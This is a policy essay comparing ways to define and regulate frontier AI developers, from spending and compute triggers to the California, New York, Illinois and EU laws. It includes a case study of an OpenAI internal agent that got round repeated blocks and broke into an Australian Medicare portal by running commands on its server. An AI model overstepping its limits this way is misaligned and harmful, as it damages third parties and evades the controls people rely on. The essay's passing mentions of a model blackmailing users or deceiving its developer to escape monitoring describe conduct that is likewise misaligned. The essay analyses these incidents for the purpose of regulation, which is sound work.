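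No research had shown that models become dangerous at that point. Supporters of SB 1047, a California bill with the same threshold, mostly wanted a rough way to pick out the generation of models after GPT-4. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, the same month OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a Microsoft paper that suggests o1-mini had about 100 billion parameters, though they warn that the figure may be wrong. A model of that size would need to be trained on about 170 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, roughly eleven times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.

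A developer can improve a reasoning model's answers after training by letting it work longer on each question. The model might become dangerous only when given a day of computing instead of a minute, but its training compute is the same in both cases. A developer can also set dozens of small models to work on one task, each far below the threshold.

Training compute has also become harder to count. Pretraining once used about 99% of it, but by 2025 observers thought the later stages of training used 10% to 20%. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a statute should include the compute used to generate artificial training data, repeat a crashed run or test a technique that fails. If a model keeps learning while it serves customers, all the compute used to serve them might count as training. Legislators' first answers to these questions differ. A recital in the AI Act counts the compute used to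 make artificial data. California's definition counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but doesn't mention artificial data, so two regulators could reach different totals for the same model.

A law could instead apply when a model has dangerous properties. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that these properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that such a trigger would reward developers for not looking for them.

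They are also wary of triggers based on use. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have required impact assessments for AI systems that affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Read literally, it might have required one from a company that advertised a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Users also can't do much about a fault that arose in training. If a model blackmails its users, it makes little sense to place the legal duties on them.

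### What a spending trigger would capture

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The total would include spending on synthetic data, failed experiments and researchers' salaries, so nobody would have to separate those costs from training costs. Because planned spending counts, a regulator could act before a new company finished its first large training run.

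Once a company qualified, the law could cover everything it does with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe several dangers that no test of a single model would reveal. A foreign government might steal a powerful new training method, an employee might sabotage the safety systems, or managers might quietly abolish an internal check on such risks. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for instance if one is a skilled autonomous agent and the other is weaker but has knowledge of biological weapons.

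Ball and Ramakrishnan compare a developer with a bank, where mismanagement can make a safe product risky overnight. A pill that has left the factory doesn't usually become riskier because of what its manufacturer does next, so drug regulators can concentrate on the product. Because a developer's conduct can change the risk, Ball and Ramakrishnan would have developers disclose new capabilities at regular intervals, and major risky decisions as they make them, whether or not anyone calls the result a new model.

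### Small firms and creative accounting

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a spending trigger would miss a small company with a dangerous model. If dangerous capabilities spread widely, they think rules for the largest companies would still be necessary but might not be adequate, and they admit they have no very good answer for the rest. A second category for smaller companies might work for a while if only a manageable number of them had such models. Otherwise governments might have to restrict who can possess or use powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure from attack.

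How soon this gap matters depends on how fast costs fall. Suppose a capability takes $1.2 billion of research this year, and the cost of reproducing it falls by two-thirds each year. Another developer could reproduce it for $400 million next year and $133 million the year after. A spending trigger tends to cover whoever reaches a capability first, so it suits new risks but not known dangers that have become cheap to reproduce.

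Spending is also hard to audit. A developer could divide its research among several companies so that none exceeded the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already deals with such evasion, for instance through the common control tests in banking regulation, and that it would be obvious in an industry with so few firms.

Their reply works better for companies that are split up than for costs that are split between uses. The same chips may train models at night and serve customers by day, and a developer near the threshold could record more of the chips' cost as customer service. A cloud provider might also supply computing power at a discount or in return for shares. But these disputes would mostly involve companies that spend close to $1 billion, because a developer that spends $10 billion couldn't plausibly hide $9 billion of it.

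### Four laws compared

None of the four laws decides whom to cover by how much a developer spends. California's law covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold, but its fullest duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. New York's and Illinois's laws have much the same structure. Ball and Ramakrishnan had called it a sensible intermediate step for a law to be triggered by a model but impose duties on the whole company.

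| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations; fullest duties above $500 million revenue | As in California | As in California | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission |
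| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new model | Publish and follow a framework; register with the state | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit | Test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and document it |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Without undue delay |
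| Supervisor | Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

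A developer's safety framework explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. All three states exclude some risks, such as those from already public information or lawful federal activity, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

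California also requires developers below the revenue threshold to publish a model's release date, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). They must also report critical safety incidents. But the clause on fines covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident cannot be fined under it.

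Illinois requires the most. A large developer must review its framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for employees to raise concerns, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries to directors. The annual audits begin in January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. The auditor must be competent and free of conflicts of interest. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the duty to publish a framework also begins in January 2028.

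These audits will check whether a developer meets the Act's framework requirements, and a developer that promises little may pass them easily. ARI distinguishes compliance, meaning a company does what its framework says, from adequacy, meaning the framework is good enough. State laws do not guarantee adequacy. Frontier developers therefore write many of their own rules, as they do with usage policies, although they can now face legal penalties for breaking them.

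The state fines are small for a large company. A developer with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in $1 million in about 13 minutes. Under the AI Act, the same company could owe up to $1.2 billion if the Commission finds that it broke the rules intentionally or negligently. Illinois's fines, which Carahsoft lists as $1 million and then $3 million, would deter such a company mainly through publicity. Victims also cannot easily enforce the state laws themselves. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under these Acts, according to Wilson Sonsini, while California lets employees sue over retaliation.

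The AI Act's threshold is ten times lower. A developer whose model crosses it must notify the Commission within two weeks but may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk as the Act defines it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on grounds such as its test results, degree of autonomy or number of business users. It can demand access to a model for testing and order the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. No state agency has comparable powers under the three American laws.

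### Three invented firms

Alder earns $30 billion a year, spends $15 billion on AI research and has used 5 × 10^26 operations to train a model.

Birch has 90 employees, $60 million in revenue and a $300 million research budget. Its best model took only 4 × 10^25 operations to train, but it reasons for hours and is as good as Alder's at breaking into computers.

Cedar is a retailer with $50 billion in revenue. It spends $1.4 billion a year on AI research. Its best model was trained with 3 × 10^25 operations and is about two years behind the frontier.

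| Trigger | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^26 | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Compute above 10^25 (EU) | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Revenue above $500 million | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| AI research spending above $1 billion | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Compute above 10^26 and revenue above $500 million (states' fullest duties) | Caught | Missed | Missed |

Alder meets every trigger. Birch, which may be just as dangerous, meets only the European one, which Cedar also meets. Cedar meets the spending trigger too, because that trigger measures effort rather than success. Raising the spending threshold to $5 billion would exclude Cedar but still wouldn't cover Birch.

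Designation is the only route that could cover Birch without also covering Cedar, because an official can look at what a model does. But someone would first have to test Birch's model, and a company with 90 employees may attract no attention until something goes wrong. With a registration requirement that had a low threshold and little paperwork, the authorities would at least know that Birch exists.

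The result could change if Birch had started from a model that another company trained and released. When a developer modifies an earlier model, California's definition includes the compute used to train the original, so Birch's total might be high enough to make it a frontier developer. Its revenue would still be too low to make it a large one. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

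### Washington without a statute

The federal government has no comparable law, but it has been holding back frontier models before release. It has not specified its criteria, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials stopped a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company. The second possibility is a reasonable worry after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

According to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. Congress also has many measures of its own to consider, including a draft called the Great American AI Act. None is law yet. ARI published its own framework in August 2026. It would cover a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Of the three invented firms,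 only Alder would be covered. ARI acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy and wants the regulator to move to a definition based on capabilities.

ARI would have the regulator set minimum standards for every framework in five areas:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats;
- offensive cyber capability;
- the automation of AI research;
- harmful manipulation;
- autonomy, including loss of control.

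Government examiners, modeled on the Federal Reserve's standing teams at the largest banks, would check both compliance and adequacy. Accredited private firms might later take over some of the compliance work, but they would never judge adequacy. Developers would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated their own research, and report any major change within four business days.

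Under ARI's rules, officials could order a developer to stop training or using a model in an emergency. The order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. An extension would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. In June 2026, the Commerce Department's export order on two of Anthropic's models stayed in place for eighteen days. ARI's rules would have required the government to defend such an order before a judge within three days or drop it.

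ARI's standards could become stricter but could never reduce the public's safety margins. This protects the standards from lobbying, but it could also preserve a costly requirement that does little good. The law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which limits the damage from such a mistake.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although President Trump would still have to sign it. A bill's sponsors will also have to decide what happens to state laws. ARI would let federal compliance satisfy a state requirement only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and was at least as protective, so states could still go further.

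### Britain's clause

Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most advanced models before release, but only because developers agree to it. In October the AI minister told Parliament that the government had been working with developers and the US government to keep this access (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). By then the Institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

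Narayan also said the government might strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, for instance so that organisations identify and report near misses with AI. The government tabled an amendment on October 19. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) described the amendment as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run tests and sanction them if they refuse. The official purpose is narrower. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government wants to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring, and that it will consult industry on secondary legislation.

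Smith's own account suggests a limit on the power. A developer could come within the bill as a critical supplier if, say, an energy company or data centre used its model. Coverage would then depend on having an essential customer, much as it does for Britain's critical third parties in finance. The bill could cover Birch if a power company used its model, although Birch meets no American threshold. It would not cover a dangerous model with no such customer. Chinese companies that release models for anyone to download could also become critical suppliers without knowing it, and Britain would have trouble making them cooperate.

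Smith objected that ministers had introduced a major power at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving perhaps one day for scrutiny. She also cited a finding by the Centre for the Governance of AI that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. The complaint about scrutiny is fair, especially if later regulations will contain most of the detail. The figures are weaker evidence against the clause, because the UK had no frontier AI law that could have caused the delays there.

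The bill was not yet law in early December. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, and the Lords were due to examine the Commons' changes on December 7, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill would also require data centre operators and some technology suppliers to report serious cyber incidents within 24 hours and submit a fuller report within 72 hours.

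The Commons committee wants much more, and listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of a legal right to test models, a duty to report AI incidents and a power to halt a release. Laws like those in American states would fill only some of these gaps. The state laws define catastrophic harm and require incident reports, and Illinois will add independent audits, but they don't give officials the right to test a model or the power to stop one.

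### Licences, registers and private regulators

Under a licensing law, a developer could not train or release a model without a regulator's approval. Illinois requires a developer to publish a report no later than the model's release, but nobody has to approve it. Ball and Ramakrishnan place nuclear regulation at the strict end of the range, with a licence for each site, continuous inspections, security clearances for staff and formal training for operators. Licensing is the surest way to stop a dangerous release, provided the regulator can recognise one. A nuclear inspector knows what a reactor should do, but experts still disagree about which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them. A licensing office would therefore have to rely heavily on judgment, and every wrong refusal would keep a useful model from the public.

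Registration requires less of developers. Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023) that developers should give the government basic, confidential information about each large model. Two states have adopted a similar requirement that applies to companies. Illinois requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement, and The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that New York had opened its registration. A register costs little and would help a regulator decide what to examine, but it doesn't make any model safer by itself. The state registers also cover only large developers, so they leave out companies like Birch.

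In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball proposed that the government authorise and oversee private bodies that set standards for developers and certify them. Certification would be voluntary and would protect a developer from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Private bodies could hire specialists and revise their standards faster than a legislature could. But they would depend on the companies they certify, and a developer could choose the most lenient body. The government would have to be willing to withdraw a lenient body's authority, even if most of the industry had joined it.

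The protection from lawsuits is the most contentious part. Ball and Ramakrishnan have taken different views on whether regulation should replace liability or make use of it. ARI rejects any immunity for developers and would give private examiners no power to make rules. It would also pay examiners through a regulator-controlled fund, limit the share of their income that could come from any one developer, and rotate them periodically. These safeguards would help Ball's scheme too, though they would not replace the deterrent effect of lawsuits.

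Asad Ramzanali and Anna Lenhart have called for a new expert agency. An agency with its own technical staff could update thresholds, designate a company like Birch and compare what several developers tell it. ARI would accept either a single authority, such as the Department of Commerce, or several. A single agency would avoid some disputes over jurisdiction, but the industry could concentrate its lobbying there and capture the agency, as airlines did with the Civil Aeronautics Board.

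These options can work together. An agency could keep a register, examine the largest companies, and require approval only for a few activities that experts broadly agree are dangerous. Private certification is harder to combine with the others if it brings immunity, because injured people would then depend entirely on the certifier's quality.

### Old faults in a new category

A category written for frontier developers avoids many of the arguments over analogy. A court can compare a training run's computing power with a set threshold instead of deciding whether a model's reply is more like cargo, speech or a compass. The category can also apply before a model has the users a platform needs or the market a product needs. California's applies once training starts.

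A category written for frontier developers need not create the kind of gap that AT&T tried to use, because the state laws add duties without exempting developers from consumer protection or tort law. That could change if Congress passed a weak federal law that overrode state rules. The category would then be worth seeking for its protections, as Section 230 status has been for platforms.

The numbers may age as badly as the two 1996 definitions did for broadband. In August 2026, only the largest training runs still reached 10^26 operations, according to ARI, but the threshold will cover more ordinary models as chips get cheaper and miss dangerous ones as training becomes more efficient. Broadband's history suggests that Congress may not fix an outdated definition for decades, so the power to revise a threshold matters more than getting the first number right.

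The new category is also narrow, because it addresses only disasters. It does not help a start-up that loses access to a model, a builder whom a chatbot accuses of fraud, or a family whose child dies after months of conversations with a chatbot. Legislators would still need the older categories, or new rules, for those harms.

Supervision is the least developed part of the American laws. California and Illinois send incident reports to emergency management offices, which specialize in disasters such as earthquakes and floods and have little experience examining technology companies. New York chose its financial regulator, whose staff already examine banks. That seems a better choice for a law whose duties cover a whole company, if the state gives the office enough people who understand how to test a model.

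## One incident under every category, and where the duties conflict

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into an Australian government website, and the government did not hear about it until September. The breach is a hard test for the categories because most of them protect a company's customers, and the victim was a third party.

### The Medicare portal breach

An agency called Services Australia runs the website, which publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. At a press conference on September 24 (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026), Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI's research team had used an internal model to look into public spending on medicine. The agent met repeated blocks and found a way round them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages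 tabled in parliament, says the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. The agent got into the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19, Canberra time.

OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server through its public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, got a list of files, and created a small test file.

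The damage was slight. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the agent had reached aggregated statistics but no individual medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). OpenAI's delay in reporting the incident caused more anger. Its security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs, but the company did not email Services Australia until September 10. It used an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff there first looked at the message almost 36 hours later. The news took nine days to get from that inbox to the prime minister's office. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate.

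OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that the company's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, apologised again to members of parliament in October. OpenAI said the breach happened during "internal training and evaluation", with a model that lacked the safeguards of its public products. Albanese's account sounds more like a research team using a model for its own work. The difference might matter to a court, because a law can exempt testing and still cover a company's everyday use of its model.

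Australia already had a 72-hour cyber incident reporting deadline for businesses that pay a ransom, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 28, 2024-25*. It did not apply here because this incident involved no ransom.

### The same breach under each label

Suppose a comparable breach happened in a country that had put developers in an existing legal category and copied the American, British or European rules for it unchanged. The developer and the victim are both in that country, the model is not on sale, and the only loss is the cost of investigating and repairing the website. Under every category, the police could investigate a suspected crime and the victim could sue for negligence. The table shows what else would follow under each one.

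| Category | Who must hear of it, and how soon | Who else can investigate | Who pays | Can anyone make the developer change the system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public utility | Nobody, unless service to customers failed | Utility commission | Developer if negligent, though it may try to charge customers | Perhaps, if the commission's powers extend to training |
| Common carrier | Nobody, unless service failed or customers' data leaked | Communications regulator, for the public service | Developer if negligent | Probably not |
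| Platform (EU) | Nobody | European Commission, for the public service | Developer if negligent | Only the public service |
| Publisher | Nobody | Nobody | Developer if negligent | Only a court |
| Product maker | Nobody, because the model is not on sale | Probably nobody before a sale | Developer if negligent; strict liability does not apply | Only a court |
| Defence contractor | Nobody, unless an intruder reached the developer's own military systems | Military, for its contracts | Developer if negligent | Only for military work |
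| Systemically important institution (US) | No fixed deadline, unless the developer's own business suffered | Federal Reserve examiners, at any time | Developer if negligent | Yes, if examiners find an unsafe practice |
| Critical supplier to finance (UK) | Nobody, unless services to financial firms suffered | Financial supervisors, for those services | Developer if negligent | Only those services |
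| Frontier developer (California) | Probably nobody, because the breach injured no one | Attorney general, if the developer broke its own safety framework | Developer if negligent; any fine goes to the state | No, the law provides only for fines |
| Developer of a model with systemic risk (EU AI Act) | AI Office, without undue delay, if the Act covers the model and the incident is serious | European Commission | Developer if negligent; any fine goes to the EU | Yes, if the Act covers the model |

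Only the AI Act might have required a prompt report. California's result is the most surprising, because legislators wrote its law for companies like OpenAI. The law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring can count without an injury, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In the accounts of the Medicare breach, however, the agent got round the victim's controls rather than its developer's. Large developers must also send the state periodic summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models, so officials might have learned of the breach eventually.

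The AI Act has two gaps. Its definition of a serious incident covers harms such as death, serious damage to property and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a test file on a statistics server is none of these. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that an agent loose on the open internet was operating in real-world conditions.

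The 72-hour deadline for defence contractors would not have solved the problem, because it protects the contractor's own systems. Many reporting laws have this limit. Wotton Kearney's *2025 WK Cyber Reporting Obligations Guide* (2025) sorts Australian duties by type of firm. For instance, a company accredited to receive consumers' banking or energy data has at most 30 days to report a security incident. Other duties depend on content. Australian hosting services must tell the police about material showing "abhorrent violent conduct" in Australia, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). Legislators generally expected the company with the information to be the victim or host of a crime. In this case the company was the source of the attack, and Services Australia seems not to have noticed anything for twelve weeks.

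American bank supervision would set no deadline for reporting this breach, because its 36-hour rule covers computer incidents that seriously disrupt a bank's business, and the breach disrupted nothing at OpenAI. Supervision would still be useful, because examiners could ask at any time how a developer monitors its agents and order changes if the answer was poor. They probably would not have found the breach themselves, since OpenAI took eight weeks to find it in its own records.

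The label makes almost no difference to who pays. Services Australia would have to prove that the developer was careless, and running an agent on the internet without the usual safeguards would be good evidence of that. If the developer were a utility, though, its customers might end up paying. In 2017 California's utility commission refused to let San Diego Gas & Electric charge its customers $379 million for the costs of wildfires in 2007, because it found the company had not managed its equipment prudently. A commission could likewise refuse to let a developer add the cost of a breach to its prices.

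Criminal law also fits the breach badly. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose AI assistant shops on Amazon's website for its users. Techdirt reports that the court read the main federal hacking law as applying to people and companies, and called the assistant "a tool, not a person". It treated the user as the one who gains access. OpenAI's agent had no outside user, so the company itself is the obvious candidate for the party that gained access. But the law requires intent, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI decided to break in.

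### When the deadline starts

Most reporting deadlines start when a company learns of an incident. A 72-hour rule would therefore have required OpenAI to report by August 15 at the latest, 26 days earlier than it did but still eight weeks after the breach. To get an earlier warning, a legislature would also have to make developers monitor their agents while the agents are working, including agents that no customer uses. The law should name a recipient as well, so that the report does not sit in a public mailbox.

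Australia is now planning a law of this kind. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a new regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cyber incidents. The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for a developer whose model causes harm that it did not take reasonable steps to stop. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone intended a break-in, but they would have to show harmful conduct, and Albanese called the direct effects of this breach minor. He did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had broken no law.

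The government expects to introduce legislation in 2027. Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists controls on training and internal deployment among the gaps in the country's law, so a British agency in the same position would also depend largely on the developer's goodwill.

### Equal service and military priority

When a developer falls into several legal categories at once, some of its duties conflict. For example, if computing power ran short, the military might want its requests answered first, while a carrier law would require the developer to treat similar customers alike.

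Telephone law has a clear rule for this. During a war, the US president can order carriers to give priority to communications essential to national defence, and the Communications Act protects carriers that obey from penalties for favouring one customer. In peacetime, FCC rules adopted in 1988 require telephone companies to install and repair certain defence and emergency users' lines before anyone else's. In the 1960s, AT&T also built AUTOVON, a separate military network on which an urgent call could cut off a less urgent one.

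For AI, a priority order under the Defense Production Act would settle most of the conflict. If a developer favoured the military without an order, merely because the military was a valuable customer, the Act would not protect it, and a court would have to decide whether the preference was unjust.

Priority also does not determine what the military may do with the model. A telephone company had no say over what officers discussed on its lines, so carrier status would have strengthened the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic could have replied that a carrier may decline a type of business it refuses everyone, but only if its bans applied to every customer.

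### Editorial freedom and the duty to carry

American broadcasters are publishers with one carrier-like duty. A station that gives airtime to a candidate for office must offer rivals the same opportunity, and it may not censor what they say. In 1956 a North Dakota station, WDAY, broadcast a Senate candidate who accused a farmers' union of a communist conspiracy. The union sued the station for libel, but in 1959 the U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that a station could not be liable for words it had no right to cut.

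Cable companies also have both roles. In 1992 Congress required them to carry local television stations, and the Supreme Court upheld the requirement in 1997, again by five votes to four. The Court accepted that cable companies exercise editorial choice, but found that the law did not favour stations for their opinions and that it served an important interest in preserving free local television.

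These cases suggest that a legislature can impose a limited duty to carry if it does not choose the message, and that a company should not be liable for words it must carry, though they give no single rule for every conflict between the two labels. A duty to sell model access on equal terms could fit within those limits. A duty to make a model present a candidate's views is different, because WDAY transmitted the candidate's own speech, while a model would write the words itself. Neither precedent decides whether the developer could refuse, or who would be liable if the model got the candidate's views wrong.

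### Military secrecy and public reporting

Publicly traded companies must disclose a material cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, but the US attorney general can postpone disclosure if it would seriously endanger national security or public safety. In April 2024, AT&T learned that hackers had copied records of calls and texts by nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department twice approved a delay, and the public found out in July.

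An official outside the company makes this decision, and the delay is temporary. Classified information gets stronger protection, since a contractor may not publish it without permission. California's frontier law accommodates these rules by letting developers remove material from their published documents for national security reasons, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and keep the full version.

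The rules leave a gap between publishing an incident and reporting it confidentially to a regulator. If an agent misbehaved on a classified network, the developer would have to tell the military, but it could not simply send the details to a state emergency office whose staff lack clearances. The office might then never learn of a fault in a model that millions of civilians also use. A federal regulator could receive both classified and unclassified reports if it had cleared staff, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does.

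Secrecy can also delay learning from a civilian incident. Australia at first published only the recommendations of its review into the Medicare breach, and Albanese suggested that it withheld the rest for national security reasons.

### Protection from failure and competition

If a frontier developer were about to fail, selling it to a rival might be the quickest way to keep its service running, but customers would then have less choice. Banking law mostly resolves this conflict in favour of stability. American law generally stops a bank from buying another if the combined bank would hold more than 10% of the country's deposits, but it makes an exception for purchases of failing banks. JPMorgan Chase was already above the limit in May 2023, when regulators seized First Republic and sold most of it to JPMorgan.

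AI developers have no equivalent exception. American courts would apply the general failing-firm defence, which requires the parties to show that the company faces imminent failure, cannot reorganise in bankruptcy, and has looked in good faith for a buyer that would do less harm to competition. That search could take months, while a developer that could not pay for its computing power might have only days. The companies best able to take over its models would be other developers and the large cloud providers. A living will could identify acceptable buyers in advance.

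Britain's experience is a reason not to let stability override competition too easily. In 2008 ministers changed merger law so they could approve Lloyds TSB's takeover of HBOS, a struggling rival, despite the competition authority's concerns. The merged bank soon needed a government rescue, which left taxpayers owning about 43% of it.
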